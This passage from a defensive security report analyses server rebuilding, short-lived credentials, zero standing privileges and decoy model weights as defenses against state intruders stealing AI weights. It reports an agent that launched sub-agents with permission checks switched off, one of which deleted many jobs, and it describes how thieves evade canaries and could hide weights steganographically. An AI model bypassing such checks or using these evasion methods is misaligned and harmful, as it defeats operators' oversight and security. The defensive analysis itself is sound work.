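(*T* − *r*) / *T* = 1 − *r*/*T*.

If the system is rebuilt weekly (*T* = 7 days) and an intruder needs one day to return (*r* = 1 day), the fraction is 1 − 1/7, or about 86 percent. If *r* is at least as long as *T*, the fraction is zero.

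| Time needed to return | Daily rebuild | Weekly rebuild | Rebuild every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 day | 0% | 86% | 97% |
| 3 days | 0% | 57% | 90% |

The zeros are somewhat too low because real return times vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the fraction of time the intruder holds a machine is 1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)). An intruder who takes a day on average to return would still hold a machine about 37 percent of the time despite daily rebuilds.

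An intruder who controls other machines on the same network can return very quickly. If the defender rebuilds 100 servers one after another, an intruder on a server not yet rebuilt can reinfect the clean ones. Rebuilding all of them at once would prevent this but would interrupt the service. A reasonable compromise is to start the new servers on a separate network that the old ones can't reach, and to move users across when everything is ready.

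The Chinese espionage group VerdantBamboo shows how an intruder can return after a clean-up. The security company Volexity found that the group had entered a victim's network at least 18 months before it was discovered in September 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). After the first clean-up, the group used stolen administrator credentials to log in to the victim's firewall, gave itself remote access to the network and put new malware on a storage device. It was back within days, according to Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion*. Volexity also found the group's malware on a firewall belonging to the company that managed the victim's computers, and believes the original intrusion came through there. Rebuilding every machine the victim owned would not have removed that malware.

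A defender therefore gains more by closing the way in than by rebuilding more often. If returning takes an hour, moving from weekly to daily rebuilds lowers the share of time the intruder has access only from 99 to 96 percent. If the intruder can't return at all, even a weekly schedule removes them after three and a half days on average, assuming they broke in at a random point in the week.

Patching during the rebuild fixes some vulnerabilities, but often too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, so attacks typically begin a week before a patch exists. Until the patch arrives, each rebuild reinstalls the vulnerability. An organization that rebuilds weekly with the latest patches might then be exposed for up to two weeks, the week before the patch and up to a week until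 the next rebuild.

### Can a rebuild interrupt a theft?

An intruder who wants to copy a file doesn't need access for long. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the intruder first compresses the file 16-fold, which research on AI model weights suggests may be possible, the transfer takes about 8 minutes.

| Transfer speed | 1 terabyte | After 16-fold compression |
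|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |

To interrupt a transfer, the defender must make *T* − *r* shorter than the transfer time. If the intruder needs an hour to return, the defender must rebuild at least every 3.2 hours to stop the 2.2-hour transfer, and at least every 68 minutes to stop the compressed one. Weekly rebuilds are too infrequent to stop either.

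An intruder whose transfer is interrupted can resume where it stopped. Suppose the intruder copies one terabyte at 10 megabits per second, and a weekly rebuild locks them out for one day. They can copy 648 gigabytes in the six days before the next rebuild, wait a day, and copy the rest in just over three more. The rebuild lengthens the theft from 9.3 days to 10.3. It would help more if it also replaced the encryption keys or deleted a partly assembled copy inside the network.

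The defender can do much more by limiting the speed of outgoing connections. Reducing it from one gigabit to 10 megabits per second makes stealing the same data take 100 times as long, which gives other defenses time to work. If the intruder needs more than a day to get back in, a daily rebuild can then interrupt the transfer and keep the intruder from resuming it.

### Where intruders stay for months

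Mandiant's figures suggest that spies go undetected for much longer than most other intruders. Kutscher gives a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean workers who obtain IT jobs under false identities. These figures exclude intruders who are still hidden.

A machine on a 30-day schedule would be rebuilt about four times in 122 days, so regular rebuilding is, in principle, best suited to slow espionage. But Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in dwell time largely to intruders who stay in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways at the boundary of a network. Organizations may rebuild ordinary servers every week but leave these devices running for years.

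*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes BRICKSTORM, a back door that suspected Chinese groups installed on network appliances and on VMware servers, which run and manage virtual machines. The intruders remained undetected for an average of 393 days, enough time for 56 weekly rebuilds. They edited startup scripts so that the back door would run again after a restart. These edits did not infect the firmware, so completely reinstalling the appliance should normally remove them. The long stays are therefore mostly evidence that organizations left these machines out of regular rebuilding, not that rebuilding them would have failed.

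The intruders also prepared for partial clean-ups, typically working through one infected system and keeping at least two others in reserve. If a defender has an independent 80 percent chance of cleaning each of three systems, the chance of cleaning all three is 51 percent. In one case, the intruders planted a new copy after the victim had begun its investigation and set it to stay silent until a date months later. Until then, investigators watching for suspicious traffic would have seen none from it, but a scheduled rebuild of that server would have removed it, which is the situation NIST has in mind.

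Reinstalling the operating system leaves a device's firmware in place. Firmware is software stored in the device's own chips, and some of it runs before the operating system. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malware that a Russian state group had written into the startup firmware of a victim's computer. LoJax could survive both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard disk.

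In September 2025, Cisco disclosed that attackers had altered the startup code of some older ASA 5500-X firewalls so that their malware survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco had seen this only on models without its hardware protections for the startup process, which check that each piece of code is authentic before running it. Owners of older devices usually have to buy new ones to get these protections.

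NIST's 2021 refresh requirement covers firmware. In the 2025 draft, Ross and colleagues omit firmware from the discussion of non-persistent components and put boot firmware protection in a separate requirement, 03.14.10E. An agency that selects only the draft's refresh requirement could therefore leave the firmware untouched.

Even new hardware may not remove an intruder if the old settings are restored. In 2023, Barracuda told customers whose Email Security Gateways had been compromised to replace the appliances, whether or not they had installed the patches. Attackers had been exploiting a flaw in these email filters since October 2022. Mandiant later reported that the attackers had hidden malicious code in the configuration database of some devices. A customer who loaded exported settings from one of those devices onto a clean replacement could have infected it.

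Any rebuild that restores user data carries some of this risk. Defenders can reduce it by re-creating settings from reviewed text files and accepting only data in simple formats that can't contain commands.

**Management systems.** Virtual machines are easy to replace, but the replacement comes from a management server that may itself be compromised. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) reports that intruders used VMware's management console to copy virtual machines, extract credentials from the copies, and create hidden machines of their own. Rebuilding the original machines would not have affected the copies. Yoder and colleagues explain that the copying was so hard to notice because the intruders never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran.

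CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes two more implants designed for the VMware software that runs beneath the virtual machines. Attackers were still targeting this layer in November 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) reported another intrusion, which exploited a previously unknown flaw.

Management systems for firewalls raise the same concern. *Unit 42 Uncovers PEERSTITCH, a Stealthy FortiGate Implant* (Gott and Westfall, 2026) describes attackers who used a flaw in FortiManager, a system for administering many firewalls together, to target more than 500 firewalls. The malware ran only in memory, so restarting a firewall should clear it, but that would achieve little if the attackers still controlled FortiManager.

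A rebuilt server will normally accept the same passwords as before, including stolen ones. In one BRICKSTORM investigation, Yoder and colleagues found signs that intruders had extracted every credential from a company's password vault. In another case, intruders installed BRICKSTORM using credentials from a vault they had already opened. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes a group that compromised both routers and the servers that check administrators' logins, which let it collect credentials as people used them.

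The order of the clean-up therefore matters. If administrators change their passwords before they remove such malware, they may hand the new passwords to the intruder. If they rebuild first and change the passwords a week later, the intruder can log in during that week. They need to issue new credentials from clean machines and cancel the old ones before the rebuilt systems accept connections. Access that expires automatically, itself a form of non-persistence, makes this easier.

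**The master image.** Rebuilding is least effective when the intruder is in the system that produces the clean copies. Every rebuild then reinstalls the malware, so *r* is effectively zero and a shorter *T* only spreads the altered image faster. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian state hackers inserted a back door into the company's network-management software during the build process. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers as a genuine update.

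The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) reports a more recent intrusion into a software developer's build and signing servers. The attackers could have tried to release malicious software through those servers, but nobody has confirmed that they did.

A digital signature would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, because it shows who signed a file, not whether the contents are safe. Two separately administered build systems that normally produce identical output from the same source code offer better protection, because a difference between their outputs reveals a change in one of them. This comparison won't detect an intruder who alters the source code, since both systems will build the same malicious version.

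### What frequent rebuilding costs

Rebuilding a machine can destroy the evidence of how an intruder got in. Without that evidence, the defender may not know which weakness to fix, and the intruder can keep returning. A 2025 US emergency directive instructed government agencies to check their Cisco firewalls and to disconnect any compromised device but leave it switched on, because cutting the power would erase its memory.

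Long intrusions already leave investigators short of evidence. Many organizations keep logs for 90 days, so when an intrusion is discovered after 393 days, the logs of the break-in have been gone for about ten months. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer and sending them to central storage. This matters even more for an organization that frequently rebuilds its servers, because rebuilding a server deletes the logs stored on it.

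Old backups can contain an intruder's malware, which makes them useful as evidence but dangerous to restore. In several cases, Yoder and colleagues found the BRICKSTORM back door only in backup images, because the intruders had already deleted it from the running systems. Restoring one of those images could have reinstalled it.

Defenders can also use rebuilds to detect intruders, by keeping some of the retired servers and comparing them with the original image. If ten servers are compromised during each cycle and the defender examines a random 5 percent of all retired servers, the chance of examining at least one compromised server is about 40 percent per cycle and 87 percent after four cycles. This works best when servers are immutable, because there are few legitimate changes to explain. It will miss malware that exists only in memory unless the defender also saves the memory.

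Frequent rebuilding also makes systems less stable. If one rebuild in 1,000 fails, an organization with 1,000 servers can expect one failure a day from daily rebuilds and 24 a day from hourly ones. A faulty image could disable every server at once, much as CrowdStrike's update did, so defenders should test each image on a few machines first. Ross and colleagues warn in SP 800-160 Volume 2 that an APT may use confusion during recovery to establish a new foothold.

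AI training runs last for weeks or months, and stopping one machine to rebuild it can stop the rest. But large clusters fail so often that developers already have to plan for interruptions. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and other training data, so that the run can resume from there.

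An operator could rebuild machines during some of these stops, or rotate in clean spares. If a full rebuild interrupts training for one hour, doing it weekly takes up 0.6 percent of the schedule and doing it daily 4.2 percent. Interrupting the uncompressed theft in the earlier example would require a rebuild every 3.2 hours, which would take up about 31 percent. A developer could probably accept the lost training time from rebuilding a cluster often enough to remove an unnoticed foothold, but not often enough to stop a fast theft.

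The checkpoints have to survive every rebuild. They contain the weights a thief would want, and some common formats can also contain code that runs when a machine loads the file. An intruder who altered such a checkpoint could reinfect the cluster each time training resumed. Developers can avoid that by using a format that stores only numbers, but the checkpoint storage system still needs separate protection.

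## What do short-lived credentials and zero standing privileges add?

Rebuilding a server does little good if the intruder can log back in with a stolen password. Short-lived credentials apply non-persistence to access. These keys, tokens or certificates expire within minutes or hours, so a thief has to use them quickly. With zero standing privileges, nobody holds powerful access permanently, and an administrator receives it only for a particular task. SP 800-160 Volume 2 covers these ideas under two of its fourteen techniques, non-persistence and privilege restriction. Privilege restriction includes raising and lowering a user's rights as circumstances change.

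### From request to expiry

Suppose an administrator needs to repair a customer database at two in the afternoon. Under zero standing privileges, her account can't open the database until she has gone through a procedure like this:

1. She logs in with a physical security key, and the access system checks that she is using a laptop the company manages.
2. She names the database, explains why she needs it and asks for one hour.
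3. The system checks that her job makes her eligible and sends the request to a colleague, who approves it.
4. An issuing service creates a token for that database and that hour, and signs it with a private key.
5. The database checks the signature and the time, lets her in, and logs what she does under her name.
6. At three o'clock the token expires, and the database refuses it.

In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft guide that NIST wrote with CISA, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) list what such a token must contain besides the signature: the issuer, the user, the system that should accept it, the time of issue, the period of validity, the time of the user's last login, and a unique identifier that prevents anyone from replaying the token. They recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour.

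Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens, so someone who connects at 2:59 can keep working long after access was supposed to end at three. To prevent this, the database also has to close the session at the deadline.

### Programs that log in to other programs

A backup program may need to read the same database every night. Traditionally, an engineer would put a password in a configuration file, where it might stay for years and anyone who copied the file would have it. Workload identity replaces that password with facts about the program that the computing platform can confirm:

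1. The platform starts the program, so it knows which image and which machine it used. It gives the program a signed, short-lived statement of identity.
2. The program presents the statement to an authorization server, whose policy allows the backup program to read this database.
3. The server issues a token that lasts an hour, and the database checks it as it would check the administrator's.
4. Shortly before the token expires, the program requests another. Nobody has to approve it.

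The program has no permanent secret to leak. But anyone who can start a program under the same identity gets the same access, so the platform needs strong protection. A program also can't touch a security key to authenticate again, so Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest checking other evidence, such as whether the machine is registered, connects from an approved network and behaves as expected. These checks will matter more as companies adopt AI agents, which are greatly increasing the number of non-human identities to authenticate, according to Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*.

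The backup program's credential expires after an hour, but the program can always get another, so its access is permanent. Short-lived credentials therefore don't amount to zero standing privileges. Several other arrangements also sound similar but give an intruder very different powers.

| Arrangement | What it limits | What an intruder with the administrator's account can do at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
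| Password rotation | How long one password works | Everything the administrator can do, until the next change |
| Least privilege | Which systems and actions the account can reach | Anything the administrator's job requires |
| Just-in-time elevation | When certain extra rights are active | Use her permanent rights, and request the others |
| Zero standing privileges | All powerful access between tasks | Nothing powerful without a new request |

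A company can use just-in-time elevation for its databases while the same administrators keep permanent control of its cloud account. It would then have short-lived access to the databases but not zero standing privileges.

Suppose ten administrators each need privileged access for two hours a week. With standing privileges, their accounts would have that access for 1,680 account-hours a week (10 × 168). If they requested access only when they needed it, the total would fall to 20 account-hours, or about 1.2 percent as much. An attacker who takes over an account at a random moment will then rarely get privileged access. But an APT that has compromised an administrator's laptop can wait there until a colleague approves the administrator's next request.

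### How long a stolen credential works

If an attacker steals a credential at a random moment in its lifetime *L*, the time left before it expires is equally likely to be anything between zero and *L*. The average is *L*/2, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

Irregular replacement makes the average worse. Suppose an organization replaces a key after 30 days, then after 150 days, and keeps alternating. The average lifetime is still 90 days, but a random theft has a five-in-six chance of falling in one of the long periods. The thief can then expect

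(1/6 × 15) + (5/6 × 75) = 65 days.

Short lifetimes help most when there is a delay between theft and use. The chance that a stolen credential with lifetime *L* still works after time *t* is 1 − *t*/*L*, or zero once *t* exceeds *L*. A day after the theft, a 90-day key has a 99 percent chance of working and a one-hour token has none. Credentials that turn up in old logs, backups or criminal markets are therefore much less dangerous if they were short-lived.

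Short-lived credentials help less against a fast transfer. A thief with a single one-hour token couldn't finish the 2.2-hour theft in the earlier example, provided the server ends the session when the token expires. But a token stolen at a random moment would last long enough for the 8-minute compressed version about 86 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the thief can't renew the credential. An intruder who controls the machine that renews it has access until they lose the machine and the last credential expires. Suppose a spy stays for 122 days, the median in Mandiant's espionage cases, and the defender then cleans the machine but forgets to cancel its credentials. The spy has access for an average of 167 days with a 90-day key, and 122 days and 30 minutes with a one-hour token. The token reduces total access by only 27 percent, even though it lasts less than a two-thousandth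 as long as the key.

That reduction still helps, because the clean-up can work even if the defender doesn't find every copied key. If the tokens also work only from approved machines, the intruder must keep using the compromised one, where somebody may notice.

### Forged tokens

An attacker who obtains the private key that signs tokens can create a token for any user, with any expiry time, without requesting access or getting approval. The issuing service will have no record of the token.

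Russian state hackers did this to some victims of the SolarWinds campaign. After entering through the altered software update, they took the signing key from each victim's login server and forged tokens that Microsoft's cloud services accepted. Multi-factor login didn't stop them, because a forged token can include a claim that the user has already passed that check.

In 2023 a Chinese group, Storm-0558, used a Microsoft key to forge tokens. The group reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558*. The key dated from 2016 and was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this kind in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage.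 The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the intrusion and found that it was "preventable and should never have occurred", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024).

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing a signing key at least every 30 days if a cloud provider uses it for several customers, every three months if it serves one customer, and every year if an organization runs its own login system. They also recommend that each key work only for the customers it belongs to. Either rule would have blocked the 2023 forgeries.

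The half-lifetime rule also applies to signing keys. A thief who steals a key once can forge tokens for an average of 15 days if keys expire after 30 days, and six months if they expire after a year. Limiting each token to an hour doesn't shorten that time, because the thief can keep forging new ones until the key expires.

For more sensitive systems, the draft requires hardware protection, such as a security module that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the login server may still be able to get signatures from the module, but only until the defender removes the intruder. Defenders can also compare the tokens their systems accept with the issuing service's records, since a token forged elsewhere will have no matching entry.

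### Tokens in browsers and at outside companies

After a user logs in, a website usually gives their browser a session token so they don't have to log in again for every page. Malware can copy this token, which lets a thief into the account without a password or second factor.

Cancelling a stolen token may not work immediately, because many systems accept any unexpired token with a valid signature without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that cutting off all of one user's access tokens may even be technically impossible in such systems. A common compromise is to pair a short-lived access token with a longer-lasting refresh token, which the user's software exchanges for new access tokens. If the issuer cancels the refresh token, a stolen access token works only until it expires, at most an hour later. But a thief who has the refresh token can keep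 getting new access tokens until someone notices.

Proof of possession offers better protection. The user's device holds a private key and must use that key each time it presents the token, so a token copied to another device is useless. An intruder who controls the user's device can still use the token there.

When an outside service holds long-lasting tokens, intruders who steal them can reach its customers' data, as happened to customers of Salesloft, a sales software company. These customers had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They exported customers' data from at least 8 to 18 August,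 Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

If the thieves had the tokens by the end of June, they could still use them at least 39 days later. One-hour tokens would have expired long before then. But Drift needed continuous access, so it would also have needed a way to renew them, and the thieves might have stolen that too. A customer could have required two approvals for each of its own administrators and still left the chat agent with permanent access to the same records.

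The thieves then searched the stolen data for passwords and long-term keys to Amazon's cloud. This is a strong argument for short-lived credentials. A one-hour token that an engineer pasted into a support request in May would be useless to someone who found it in August, but a permanent key might still work. A false key planted in those records could also have raised an alarm.

### Emergencies and routine approvals

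An access system can fail just when administrators need it. In October 2021 a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers and disabled internal tools its engineers would normally use to fix the problem. Short-lived credentials increase this risk. If the issuing service is down for three hours, every one-hour token expires, while most 90-day keys keep working.

Organizations keep emergency accounts that always have powerful access and bypass the normal approvals. If the password for one is in a shared folder, an intruder who finds it can skip the request procedure. It's safer to keep the credential offline, require two people to retrieve it, send an alert whenever someone uses it, and replace it afterwards.

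Approvals can also become a formality. Someone who handles 20 requests a day will see about 5,000 a year, perhaps all of them legitimate, and has little reason to study each one. Suppose any one of five colleagues can approve a request, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of approving one from an intruder. If the intruder's request reaches all five, the chance that at least one approves it is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). Sending it to one designated colleague lowers the chance to 30 percent, and requiring approval from two lowers it to 9 percent. But if the second approves whatever the first has approved, instead of judging independently, the chance is still 30 percent.

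People may turn off approvals for AI agents altogether. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an employee of the AI developer Anthropic gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the checks.

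Good measurements of how many intrusions time-limited access prevents are hard to find. Google has estimated that a related system could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. That system requires changes to running services to go through automation, software checks or a logged emergency route. But this is an operator's estimate about accidents, so it is weak evidence about espionage. Operators could produce more relevant evidence by counting how often someone presents an expired token from an unfamiliar network. Some of those attempts would involve stolen tokens that expiry had made useless, and without a count, the only trace of them is a refused request in a log.

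### What AI developers have published

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically after an unspecified period. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, privileged cloud identities must also authenticate again every hour. The company rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines.

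The August 2026 report still lists these measures among ten security controls. However, rud.is notes that Anthropic removed caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the hourly rule has important exceptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the protections but allows the specific measures to change. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which access to weights requires approval from several people and permissions expire unless renewed.

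Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop APTs or "sophisticated insiders", both of which the 2025 document puts out of scope. The document defines these insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access, which includes the employees who use the approval procedure. Because the definition allows for persistent access, the published controls don't establish that Anthropic has zero standing privileges.

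In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. According to rud.is, the key gave them roughly two weeks of access to several models, though not to their weights. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. A key that expired after an hour would have helped only if the contractors couldn't exploit the flaw again to get a new one.

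Theft of model weights raises the same renewal problem. The servers that run a model must load its weights whenever they start, without waiting for a person to approve. An intruder who controls one of these servers could therefore copy the weights without requesting access. Time-limited approval makes a stolen employee account much less useful, but the servers need other protections, such as limits on how fast data can leave them.

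## Could decoy weights detect a theft in progress?

Decoy weights are false or low-value model files that no legitimate user has a reason to open. They could reveal an intruder who searches a developer's storage for anything that looks like a model, but would probably miss one who already knows which file is real or who takes the weights from a server running the model. There seems to be no public test of how often they would work.

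A developer could set this kind of trap in three ways, which raise the alarm at different points in a theft.

| Design | What sets off the alarm | Stage of the theft | How an intruder avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False checkpoint | Reading a false model file in the developer's storage | The intruder is choosing what to copy | Goes straight to the real file |
| False credential or path | Trying a planted key or address that seems to lead to weights | The intruder may not have found the storage yet | Uses access they already have |
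| Call-home file | Loading the file into a program | The file has usually left the network | Loads it offline or without running its code |

False credentials are ordinary honeytokens that appear to give access to model weights. A developer might save a fake cloud key on an engineer's machine under a name like "weights-prod-read", or add the address of an empty storage folder to a configuration file. The developer doesn't have to build a convincing decoy model, and an intruder who tries the key or the address may set off an alarm before reaching any real weights.

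### Files that call home

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to make a model file that contacts its owner. The method uses Pickle, a format in which Python programs save objects. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can run other code. NVIDIA's security staff use this weakness for defense:

1. The defender registers a unique internet hostname with Thinkst, a company that sells canaries.
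2. A script adds a short piece of code to the model file. The code looks up that hostname, and the model otherwise works as before.
3. The defender puts the file somewhere authorized users are unlikely to go, under a name such as "super_secret_model.pkl".
4. When someone loads the file, their computer asks the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, where to find the hostname. Thinkst receives the request and sends an alert.

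Each file can have its own hostname, so the defender can also tell from the alert which copy the thief took. A DNS request often gets through even when a network blocks most other outgoing connections. NVIDIA suggests that the hidden code could also collect details about the thief's computer.

But the alarm only works if the thief is careless. Safetensors, a newer format, stores no instructions, so it can't carry the canary. NVIDIA itself prefers safetensors and recommends the canary for organizations that still need Pickle. A single Pickle file might look out of place at a developer that has switched to safetensors. A thief can also examine a Pickle file without running it. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular library for building models, block arbitrary code in Pickle files by default.

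The defender gets no alert if the thief opens the file offline, as with documents that contain hidden links, and a state team that has just stolen an unfamiliar file has good reason to open it offline. NVIDIA describes an alert that arrives months after the defender planted the file, but the example is hypothetical and doesn't come from a real theft or a test.

### Four ways to look for the weights

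Suppose a developer stores *m* real copies of a model and *n* false ones. An intruder who opens one at random chooses a decoy with probability

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

A thief who picks one copy at random from nine decoys and one real copy has a 90 percent chance of picking a decoy. However, the developer may not know how many real copies exist. RAND, a US research organization, warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* about backups, copies that research teams keep for themselves, and forgotten training checkpoints. With 20 such copies besides the main one, the chance of picking a decoy falls to 9 in 30, or 30 percent.

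The developer would then need 189 decoys to get back to 90 percent. Deleting the 20 extra copies would also restore the 90 percent and leave fewer files to steal. This should be feasible, since weights are easier to keep in one place than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research ideas, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

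The formula is a reasonable starting point for an intruder who has stolen a storage account and searches it for words like "checkpoint" or "weights". Even this intruder can usually see each file's name, size and date before opening it, and will find some files more promising than others. If each decoy is only *w* times as likely to attract the intruder as a real copy, the probability becomes

*wn* / (*wn* + *m*).

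With nine decoys and one real copy, a *w* of 0.1 lowers the probability from 90 to 47 percent, and a *w* of 0.01 lowers it to 8 percent. AI agents may be relatively easy to catch this way, since they explored widely enough to touch a canary in every Tracebit run that included them, although those canaries were not false model files.

An intruder who has reached the servers that run the model has less need to search, because every server loads the weights when it starts, and its settings and network connections lead to the real file. No server reads the decoys, so *w* is close to zero and a hundred decoys are hardly better than one. Spare servers could read the decoys to create artificial traffic. This would be practical, since reading a terabyte at 100 gigabits per second takes only 80 seconds, but a patient intruder might notice that those servers never handle customer requests.

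A researcher who works on the model already knows which file is real and would open a decoy only by mistake. Decoys have some chance of catching an employee from another department who goes looking for the weights, if the developer tells only a small security team about them. An outside intruder may be able to find out which file is real by asking a researcher. RAND points out that a spy who recruits an employee can pretend to be anyone and invent a story that suits the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks the story is harmless might reveal where the weights are without opening a file.

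The fourth intruder controls a server that is already running the model. The intruder can copy the weights from that server's memory without opening a stored file, so a decoy checkpoint would not trigger an alarm.

A detection rate calculated from *n* and *m* could therefore be badly misleading. Suppose nine decoys catch 90 percent of intruders who search by name and none of the others. If half of all intruders search by name, the decoys catch 45 percent overall. If only one in ten does, they catch 9 percent. The second case may be closer to the truth for APTs that have spent months studying the network.

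### How real does the false model have to be?

Before opening a file, an intruder can often see its size, location, dates and owner, and sometimes which machines read it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a two-gigabyte file with that model's name would look wrong. Storing ten full-size decoys would cost only about $3,000 a year at typical cloud prices of a little over $20 per terabyte per month.

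Choosing where to put the decoy is harder. A valuable model that every employee can read looks suspicious. But if the decoy is behind the same protections as the real weights, an intruder who reaches one can probably reach the other. The defender may then have to respond to the alarm in the time it takes to copy the real file.

A real training run also leaves settings, logs, test results and checkpoints saved at regular intervals, so a single finished model with none of these would stand out. Like other decoys, a false model becomes outdated, in its case when the company releases newer models.

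The decoy's contents also matter, because the thief can test the file after stealing it. Random numbers would fail a quick check, because trained weights have recognizable statistical patterns. The thief can also run the model and ask it questions and, if the developer sells access to the real model, compare the answers with those from the public service. A decoy that passed all these tests would itself be a valuable model, so the developer would still lose something valuable if it were stolen.

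The decoy could be an old model, or a freely available one under a false name, so that the thief gains little. But a thief who compares a renamed model with the public original will soon recognize it.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes another possibility, intended for models with publicly released weights. The developer trains the model so that if someone removes its refusals, it answers dangerous requests with plausible instructions that get one critical element wrong. A decoy built this way could sound convincing but be useless for making a weapon. It would still be useful for ordinary work such as programming, because the method tries to preserve harmless abilities.

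*InferD* (2026) takes the opposite approach, describing a honeypot that imitates the servers on which companies run AI models but contains no model. It argues that a real model would be expensive to run, would have response times that vary in ways an attacker could measure, and would be open to abuse by intruders. The honeypot is for studying attacks from the internet, so it doesn't have to fool a thief who tests a stolen file.

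A developer can avoid most of this dilemma by setting the alarm to go off when someone first reads the decoy file. A thief who tests the contents, even by reading only the first few kilobytes, will already have set it off, so the decoy only has to look convincing until it is opened. The storage system should send a record of each read to a log that its own administrators can't change.

Waiting for a complete download would delay the defender by 2.2 hours for a terabyte at one gigabit per second. Waiting for the thief to run the model could take days, and the alarm might never come. Running the model will probably also show the thief that it is a decoy, and the thief will then be more careful about what to open next, so the defender should act before that discovery.

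### What developers and standards have proposed

NVIDIA's altered Pickle file comes closest to a published design for decoy weights, and no AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses them. Tracebit reports that Anthropic uses honeypots in its security program, that OpenAI recommends deception against AI attackers, and that Google DeepMind proposes honeypots for detecting misaligned agents (AI agents that pursue goals their developer did not intend). Tracebit does not say that any of these honeypots imitate model weights. Developers may have decoy weights without disclosing them, since most organizations in the NCSC's trials preferred not to advertise their use of deception.

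The most demanding security plans focus on keeping the weights from leaving. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes draft requirements for resisting top-priority operations by the most capable states. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that run only approved code. Hardware would limit the rate of outgoing data so strictly that copying a model would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

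The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. It leaves out NIST's control on decoys, but a developer could plant a simple decoy in an afternoon, so the omission doesn't mean that Thiergart and colleagues rejected decoys.

Decoys are also absent from the ten priorities that experts ranked as most important in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts, including people from AI companies and governments. Two of the ten, confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for storing weights, would protect weights directly. In confidential computing, hardware shields data from the rest of the machine while a processor uses it. Both measures could help against an intruder on a running server, whom a decoy checkpoint can't detect.

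In machine learning research, the word "honeypot" usually refers to defenses against a different problem. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews defenses against attackers who imitate a model by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. These attackers never access the weight file, so experiments with these defenses provide no evidence about false checkpoints.

### A tripwire that needs no decoy

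An intruder who has copied weights from a running server still has to get them out. A company that sells access to a model sends customers enormous amounts of text, and the intruder could hide the weights in that text, a few bits at a time, for an accomplice posing as a customer. Hiding data in something that looks innocent is called steganography.

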